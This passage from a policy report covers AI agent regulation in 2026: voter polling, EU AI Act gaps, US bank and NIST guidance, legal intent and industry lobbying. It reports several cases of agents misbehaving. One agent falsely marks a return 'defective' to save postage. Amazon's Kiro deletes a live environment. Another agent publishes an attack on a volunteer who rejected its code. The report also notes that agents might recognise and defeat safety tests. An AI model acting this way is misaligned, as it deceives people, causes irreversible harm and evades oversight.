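People were choosing the better of two options, so neither figure is the "real" level of support. Comparing the two suggests that most voters who chose the ban did so because the alternative was no rules, and were satisfied with something milder once it was available. Respondents were also not asked about the narrower ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed.

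The institute got its highest figures from a different format, which asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should ensure someone addressed it. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The second statement also combines a claim about danger with a claim about Congress, so respondents who accepted only one of them could not express that view. The off-switch statement did not specify a mechanism or a price.

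Polls differ on which age groups are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The institute asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, while AP-NORC's result came from a survey about AI's pace and the government's priorities. A young person who uses AI every day might well be excited about it and also think it is moving too fast. Differences between groups are therefore much less certain than the overall majority for some kind of regulation.

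### What happens when people learn about the risks

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned news headlines to participants in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described harms it was already causing, and others described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall and remained much higher.

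In these experiments, people could become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another, which suggests that concern about other AI subjects may not crowd out concern about agents. Congress has limited time, though, and could still give agents little attention even if voters can worry about every danger at once.

Other experiments suggest that warnings have more effect on people who already know something about the subject. Heinrich and Witko (2024, summarised by Bullock and colleagues) presented AI as a threat to jobs and found that this increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If warnings about agents work similarly, they will have less effect on people who do not know what an agent is.

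A change of mind also has to last if it is to affect an election. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read opinion articles on subjects such as tax and climate policy. The articles shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. None of the articles was about AI, and a full article makes a stronger case than a headline. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that a good argument about agents might shift opinion modestly, and for longer than the subject stays in the news.

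Such a shift might not change how anyone votes. About four in five Americans already want AI to stay under human control, so few are left to persuade. Voters would have to start caring more about AI relative to other issues. These experiments measured worries and policy views, but not how much AI affected people's choice of candidate.

### Where AI ranked in the 2026 midterms

Shortly before the congressional elections of 3 November, AI was well behind the leading issues for voters. In an October AP-NORC poll, 35% named it among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).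 *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

| Poll | What people judged | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for their vote | AI: 35% | Iran war: 64% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | High priority for the next Congress | New AI laws: about 40% | Lower cost of living: about 80% |
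| Gallup, 1–19 October | Extremely important to their vote | Building data centres: 30% | Iran: 47% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October – 2 November | Very important or the most important issue | Limiting data centres: 42% | Keeping transgender women out of women's sports: 38% |

All of these questions let people call several issues important, and AI does worse when they have to pick one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living as the top issue, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That left 13% for everything else, including people with no answer. The AP Voter Poll was much larger, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten of them named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten the state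 of democracy, which left about three in ten for AI, health care, immigration and the war.

These rankings all date from two or three months after the agent incidents. Without the same question from the spring, they can't show whether AI had risen. The closest comparison is a Quinnipiac question about attitudes to AI. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster described as little changed since March. Support for regulation was also high before the incidents. In January and February, 81% of likely voters in closely fought House districts and Senate races told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred guardrails to no regulation. In June, 74% of the institute's national sample expected AI to become a more important political issue, though this does not show that they would vote on it.

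CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Unlike an agent that runs on a distant server, a data centre has neighbours, who can attend a planning meeting and may worry about their electricity bills. In Olson's terms, its costs are concentrated, so the people who bear them have a reason to organise.

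It is harder to tell whether data centres changed anyone's vote. In exit polls that CBS News (2026) published on election night, Ohioans who opposed a local data centre backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat. But so did people who rated the economy badly, and many voters must have belonged to both groups. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they gave other things more weight and voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

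Senator Bernie Sanders later said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The exit polls support him on data centres, but they are little evidence that voters wanted rules for agents. A law that limited data centre construction would not require anyone to log what an agent does or keep a way to stop it.

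### Why a large majority can have little influence

A legislator who wants to be re-elected cares less about how many people support a rule than about how many would change their vote because of it. Suppose a district has *N* voters. A share *s* supports the rule and a share *o* opposes it, and the chance that a person votes on this issue alone is *a* for supporters and *b* for opponents. Backing the rule then changes the legislator's total by:

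votes gained = N(s × a − o × b)

If the AI Policy Institute's figures of 78% support and 8% opposition held in a district with 100,000 voters, the rule would have 78,000 supporters and 8,000 opponents there. Suppose 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents chose their candidate based on this issue (both percentages are invented). A legislator who backed the rule would gain 780 votes and lose 800, a net loss of 20, even though supporters outnumber opponents almost ten to one.

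In the same calculation, supporters outnumber opponents so heavily that backing the rule would lose the legislator votes only if opponents were nearly ten times as likely as supporters to choose a candidate over this issue. Nothing in these polls suggests that ordinary opponents feel so strongly. A more realistic problem is that hardly anyone in either group votes on it. If one supporter in a thousand did and no opponents did, the legislator would gain 78 votes. She could probably gain more by spending the same months on the cost of living, and she would avoid provoking companies that can pay for campaigns.

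Voters also find it hard to punish inaction. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters hold a legislator responsible only if they notice an effect, can connect it to something the government did, and can see the legislator's part in it. An opponent can use a member's vote against a popular bill in an advertisement, but not if the bill never reaches a vote. And until an AI agent causes visible harm, voters have no effect to notice.

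Arnold also held that legislators worry about opinions that voters do not yet act on, because a disaster or a skilful challenger could prompt voters to act. A large majority that already agrees is easy to mobilise, so its influence could grow quickly after a serious incident. This is one reason focusing events can matter even when they change few minds.

Even without a disaster, four in ten voters is a sizable share. According to Sanders and Catalini, about as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and Democratic leaders named oversight of it as one of their main plans for the next Congress. But about six in ten Democratic voters called those investigations one of the highest priorities, so the party had its own supporters to satisfy. Voters in both parties are similarly concerned about controlling AI, and many voters trust neither party to deal with it. This makes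 a bipartisan law easier to imagine, but neither party has much to fear from its own voters if it delays.

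## Laws written before agents, and what legal analysis finds missing

The European Union passed its broad AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a disaster or for voters to demand a law. The Act applies to any company that sells AI in Europe, including American ones, but its drafters settled most of the text before agents were on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the Act's main provisions and concludes that they suit agents badly. Noam Kolt also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article that proposed banning the most capable long-term planning agents, so at least one of the three already believed that agents need special rules.

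### A law that keeps arriving later

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal followed the approach of EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against a list of requirements before selling it. Negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the process. The European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, a month before Cohen and colleagues published their warning about long-term planning agents and two months before Google previewed its agent for returning shoes. The Act entered into force that August, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages.

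The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include human oversight, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved a postponement. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even if the new dates hold, the first of these duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

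Gardhouse and colleagues name late technical standards as a key reason for the postponement. The standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023, are supposed to tell companies how to comply. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since a company can hardly prove that its system is accurate enough if nobody has said how to measure accuracy. The extra time could also help with agents. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) urged the Commission to ensure that the standards committee addresses agents explicitly.

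The law that postponed these duties also added new bans. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, both taking effect on 2 December 2026. European legislators acted fastest on a harm with identifiable victims, as the US Congress did with the Take It Down Act.

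### One office agent under the Act

A haulage company might rent an agent to read email, pay invoices, book travel and chase late deliveries, with a manager reading a summary every Friday. One company trained the underlying model, and another added the scaffolding and sells the finished agent. The Act calls the first the "provider" of a model, the second the "provider" of a system, and the haulage company the "deployer".

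The agent counts as an AI system under the Act. The definition covers machines that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An invoice payment is such an output. But most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so meeting the definition has few consequences by itself.

A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of such a product, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include recruitment, education and policing. Invoices and travel bookings are not on the list, so an agent sold for ordinary office work would usually not be high-risk. But draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk unless the provider ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions,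 contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

If the software company does this properly, the Act requires little of anyone who sells or uses the agent beyond basic duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

A few months later, the manager tells the agent to rank the applicants for a driving job. Recruitment is on the list of sensitive areas. If her instruction counts as changing the system's purpose, the haulage company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that the drafters designed for software makers. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt, however, if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt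 the system for high-risk use. So the wording that keeps the agent out of the high-risk category could leave the haulage company with a provider's duties and no right to the original provider's help.

The Act therefore reaches this agent mainly through its model. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. These duties already apply, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Regulators presume that a developer that follows the code complies with the Act, while one that refuses to sign, as Meta has, must show compliance in some other way. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

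The code requires every signatory to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also test a model with the tools and scaffolding that turn it into an agent, and allow a margin of safety for what the tests miss. To comply, a developer might give an agent a long job, such as handling customers' requests, and check whether it starts to pursue its goal in ways nobody intended.

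The code is much vaguer about what a developer should do after finding a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific measures in it for controlling agents, such as an emergency stop built into the model. They also consider its safeguards better suited to a single harmful request than to an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy. The code relies heavily on testing, so an agent that recognised a test could defeat it.

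### Products that change after inspection

An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings much more than that of a lift, which an inspector can expect to work the same way in any building. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. In a later trial, with newer models and a second agent as "CEO", it did much better. But the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This shows that success in one office can be a poor guide to performance in the next, though it doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary offices, because journalists have good reason to provoke an agent.

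The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. The accuracy requirement works for image-recognition software because testers can compare its answers with the correct ones. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such software with an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to compare its choices with. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour under changing conditions, is a better measure for agents, but the Act links it mainly to backups and fail-safes, which would not detect that an agent's objective had gradually shifted.

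The Act's reliance on intended use makes even simpler software hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% of 106 AI uses to a risk category. The study dates from March 2023, a year before Parliament approved the final text, so the share may be lower now. But a single agent can have many uses, some of them close to the boundary of the high-risk category. An agent that analyses leases for a property company might end up doing something like evaluating evidence if there were a lawsuit over one of the leases, and that could make it high-risk.

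### Supervising an agent that has already acted

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, notice when something goes wrong, override their output and stop them in a safe state. Software that only recommends whether to grant a loan has no effect until a person agrees, but an agent may send the money before anyone checks its decision.

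Checking everything an agent does would take far too long, and spot checks can reveal repeated mistakes but offer little protection against a single irreversible one. Suppose the office agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the manager needs 30 seconds to check each one. A full review would take her almost 17 hours. Checking a random 5% would take 50 minutes and give her about a 64% chance of spotting at least one of 20 similar mistakes, but only a 5% chance of catching a single disastrous payment.

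Stopping the agent may not help either. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, and an agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments leaves the accounts inconsistent. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. There is also a gap between providers' and deployers' duties. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, and deployers must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to carry out the measures the provider has specified.

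Article 14 may be more workable than this criticism suggests. It requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", but it does not require a person to approve every action. Spending limits, automatic alerts and approval before irreversible steps might satisfy it, depending partly on the unfinished standards. The problem is still theoretical, because the duty begins in December 2027 and no regulator has yet tried to apply it to an agent.

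### Many companies behind one agent

When the office agent pays the wrong supplier, each company involved has only some of the relevant information. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users know how they use the models but may never learn of the weaknesses. The company in between, which adapts the model for a particular job, is often smaller and less technically skilled than the developer. Companies may also withhold information for commercial reasons. Some risks arise only when several products interact, so they might not be revealed beforehand even if every company shared everything it knew.

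The Act tries to solve this by requiring companies to pass information down the chain. Model developers must give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what those models can and cannot do. But it is unclear how much detail this requires, and a developer might offer only general warnings. The businesses that supply an agent's tools, such as a payment service or a browser, mostly fall outside the Act's categories, and the Act relies on contracts to cover them.

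A cautious buyer cannot easily find the missing information elsewhere. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue by Leon Staufer and colleagues of the technical and safety features of agents already in use, found that most developers disclose little about safety testing. The haulage company cannot tell whether a developer that publishes no results ran thorough tests or none at all.

Divided responsibility also makes accidents harder to report. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live computing environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage in the company's cloud service. Amazon blamed the access permissions that its staff had set. The two accounts could both be right, since an agent can delete a system only if it has permission. The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident when there is a causal link to its AI. If each company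 can blame another's settings, each has an excuse not to report the incident.

### Who writes the standards

A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sets the details of the duties for high-risk systems. Most of its members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money to take part or do not know that they can. In most cases, providers judge for themselves whether their systems comply, and high-risk systems need approval before sale only in limited circumstances.

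The committee's composition fits the prediction, drawn from Olson's theory, that developers do best at this stage, but it does not show that companies weakened the result. Industry has long helped to write European product standards, and engineers who build agents know things about them that regulators don't. A more specific complaint about the code of practice is that leading American developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute this complaint to a 2025 article that one of them, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote, so the article is not independent support for their argument.

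The standards leave companies plenty of discretion. One, for example, describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum score a system must reach before sale. The code likewise calls for developers to choose measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art" and to justify their choice. This flexibility helps the rules keep up with fast-changing technology, but it also leaves more room for dispute when a regulator thinks a developer's choice is too lenient.

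### Who enforces the Act

National authorities enforce the duties for high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office handles both. But if a Polish software company builds a high-risk agent on an American developer's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, so investigators at one may need evidence held by the other. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the AI Office's role, which should make such cases less common. The office still needs national authorities to take coercive steps on their territory.

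The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, just short of its target of 140, spread over six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, which has about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The comparison is rough, because METR invents new tests, while a regulator can hire outside evaluators to run them. But the office still needs enough in-house experts to judge the evaluators' findings.

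It also has trouble paying for them. Gardhouse and colleagues collected figures for technical jobs, converted into US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| European offices of leading AI companies | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures come from websites where employees report their own pay. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap shown in the table. Still, the British institute faces similar competition for staff and offers much higher pay, so Brussels's pay scales seem to be a choice that governments could change.

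Slow hiring and a lack of computing power add to the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the office would get the computers it needs to test frontier models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

### A footnote for American banks

American bank regulators deliberately left AI agents out of their new guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty or misused calculation. Three federal agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 version. It describes good practice for the statistical models behind lending and other decisions. A bank should validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what happens, and have independent experts challenge it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and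 agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but doesn't define either term.

If a bank's agent uses an ordinary credit-scoring model before offering someone a loan, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that decides what to do with the score.

The exclusion has less practical effect than it seems to. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for anything excluded. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that agents therefore remain subject to the general expectations that apply to all banks. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices, whatever the technology. But banks lack an agreed way to validate an agent.

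The officials named agents and gave the speed of change as their reason for the delay, which makes the footnote a clear example of the pacing problem. Ignorance of agents could explain the silence of most members of Congress, but it cannot explain this delay. The officials also had a fair case for waiting. The previous guidance lasted 15 years, and detailed advice on the agents of April 2026 might have been out of date by the end of the year.

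But banks did not have to wait. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a report in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, said banks "may consider expanding" their use of agents for material financial decisions. Alongside the April guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request helps agencies decide whether to write new rules. It imposes none itself, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out.

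### Unfinished American standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began a programme on agent standards in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a paper about their identity.

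In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".) The practices include limiting what an agent can access and building ways to stop it quickly. The document leaves several items for future work, including a common scale for rating the severity of incidents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to defend against them, and invited comments until 18 December.

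NIST produced drafts and voluntary advice on agents within nine months, which is fast for standard-setting. The European committee has spent more than three years on standards that were not written with agents in mind. But developers can ignore NIST's advice without penalty, unless a law, a contract or a court later treats it as the measure of reasonable care.

### Proving what an agent intended

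Many laws depend on what someone knew or meant. In the shoe-return example, a user told an agent to keep costs down, and it ticked "defective" to avoid an $8 postage charge. Fraud generally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The user never saw the form, and the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind. The shop could still claim the $8 from the user, but nobody may have committed fraud, even if a million users' agents did the same thing and shops lost $8 million. The developer's legal position would weaken as complaints came in, because a company that knows what its agent is doing and does not stop it begins to look reckless.

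Competition law has a similar difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations whose pricing software learned to keep margins high. Cartel law usually requires an agreement or some other contact between competitors, but two programs may raise prices without either if each learns separately that undercutting the other is unprofitable. The software was much simpler than today's agents, but researchers measured an effect on prices. Most of the gaps that lawyers find in the rules for agents are not backed by similar measurements.

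A prosecutor normally proves intent from emails, testimony and conduct. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this record is less useful as evidence than it looks. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its decision may be plausible without being true.

Legislators can avoid some of this by writing rules that do not depend on the agent's state of mind. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care. The October advice from NIST, NSA and CISA is compatible with this approach. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An investigator can look for such incidents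 by comparing the operator's instructions with the logs. An incident does not count if a hacker tricked the agent with hidden commands, because the hacker instructed it.

Applying the definition requires judgement, because it also covers limits that the operator never wrote down. A user who tells an agent to "keep costs down" presumably doesn't want it to lie to the shop. But short instructions leave a lot unsaid, and people may disagree afterwards about what was obvious.

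### What general law already covers

Some of the apparent gaps may not matter, because courts can apply laws that never mention AI. In *AI Agents* (Shamir, 2024), an analyst at RAND Europe described a narrower version of this view, that rules for language models would also cover agents because agents run on those models. He thought this was too optimistic, since an agent can carry out a harmful plan that a chatbot could only describe. The argument is stronger for general law, because much of it concerns the harm and who must pay for it, whatever tool caused it.

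Contract law dealt with a form of this problem long ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A newer United Nations model law, which Reed and colleagues cite, makes the user of an automated system responsible for the contracts it makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

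Companies have also had little success blaming their software. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts and concerned a chatbot rather than an agent, but a shop that blamed the AI agent handling its returns would face the same objection.

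Product liability is expanding too. A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Makers are strictly liable for injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by defective products, and courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it, so the haulage company would have to rely on its contracts if the agent paid the wrong supplier. The Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

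| What an agent does | Law that already applies | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid refund | Consumer law, under which the shop owes the money whoever refused it | Many customers give up without complaining |
| Agrees to a contract that nobody at the company wanted | Contract law, which will often bind the company | Deciding whether the other side should have noticed a mistake |
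| Deletes a customer's family photos | Product liability and negligence | Finding out which company's product failed |
| Keeps prices high alongside a competitor's agent | Competition law | There may be no agreement between the companies |
| Breaks into another company's computers | Civil claims for the damage, and hacking laws if a person intended it | There may be no such person |

Existing laws cover everyday harms fairly well. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund has the same rights whether an employee or an AI agent refused it. A special law on agents would add little to those rights, but it could make them easier to use, for example by requiring the shop to keep logs.

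Negligence is less reliable because, as Reed and colleagues stress, it depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk, and an agent can surprise everyone involved. This should become less of a problem as incidents accumulate. After the Kiro outage, for instance, a company that lets a coding agent delete live systems without approval can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

General law also depends on finding the person responsible. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that in February 2026, a volunteer rejected an agent's software contribution, and the agent then wrote and published an article attacking him. Defamation law may well offer a remedy, but a victim needs to know whom to sue, and an agent can publish under a name that can't be traced to anyone. Shamir supported giving agents identifiers, much like serial numbers, that would let investigators trace their actions to their operators.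 NIST is working on the technical side. In October 2026, Booth was still setting out design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

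## Money, lobbying and competition with China

Closing these legal gaps would impose costs on an industry that has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. AI companies and their backers spent heavily on lobbying and elections in 2026, but public records don't show that the money changed a vote, and several of their largest efforts to influence elections failed. The industry's investment in AI and the fear of falling behind China may matter more, because they give officials reasons to hold back on regulation even without lobbying.

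### The investment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make more than $720 billion of capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, as Chang reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Most of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them, though Amazon's total also covers its warehouses. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the companies' forecasts for the year changed:

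| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's forecast had been $5 billion higher in July. The company lowered it because other firms delivered computing capacity late, not because of any rule.

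Spending on this scale gives a government reasons not to interfere. Construction creates jobs and growth before the next election. Millions of people also own shares in these companies through their pensions, so a rule that lowered expected profits could make voters poorer within days.

Long contracts also make delay expensive. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. If a regulator held back a new model for six months, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment, but here it began before most customers depended on agents.

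The investment also creates opponents. In November's elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A politician who defends the building boom for the sake of growth may therefore lose votes where data centres are built.

### How much depends on agents

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its losses also grew, and the *Wall Street Journal* considers it still far from profitable, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the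 year, with $16.3 billion in the first half and therefore about $16.9 billion in the third quarter.

At that pace, the two companies would have about $108 billion in annual revenue. If the equipment the four technology giants are buying lasted five years, replacing one year's purchases would cost them about $144 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because buildings last longer than chips and the giants also earn money from AI in their own products. Still, investors expect far more revenue than AI produces now. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

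Much of OpenAI's recent revenue growth came from businesses. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said business sales had doubled in a quarter and now made up half of revenue, while consumer sales had grown by 20%. If so, business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, accounting for roughly three quarters of the company's growth. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, and Dots, a platform for business agents. But business sales also include chatbots and direct access to models, so agents may account for much less than three quarters of the growth.

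The market for agents is potentially much larger than the market for chatbots. OpenAI has just over 100 million subscribers, who would bring in about $24 billion a year if each paid $20 a month. Companies that sell agents can compete for the money employers now spend on wages, which exceeds $10 trillion a year in the United States. A company that captured 2% of that would earn more than $200 billion a year.

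Rules for long-horizon agents therefore threaten the expected return more than rules for chatbots do. Labeling AI-generated pictures would cost companies little, but Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions would restrict the product meant to repay the investment. Companies also want agents for their own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

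### What companies spent on lobbying

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

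OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news service of the watchdog group POGO. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million.

The two counts of lobbying spending differ, though both show that it rose quickly. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million that quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, which would make the total considerably lower. The two sources probably counted differently. For instance, adding the reports of hired lobbying firms to a company's own report counts some of the money twice.

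These sums are small compared with what a rule could cost. A rule that took 1% of OpenAI's revenue would cost the company about $400 million a year at its third-quarter pace. By Olson's reasoning, a $4 million campaign against the rule would break even if it raised the chance of blocking the rule by one percentage point.

The reports list the issues and bills that each organisation lobbied on, but not which side it took or which members it met. Meta's $5.9 million could have paid for lobbying on children's safety, taxes or agents. Companies also want different things. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that some security firms, including Palo Alto Networks, supported a September bill on standards for agents. A company that sells protection against rogue agents has an interest in such standards.

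### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. That is less than OpenAI took in on an average day in the third quarter. Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

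| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
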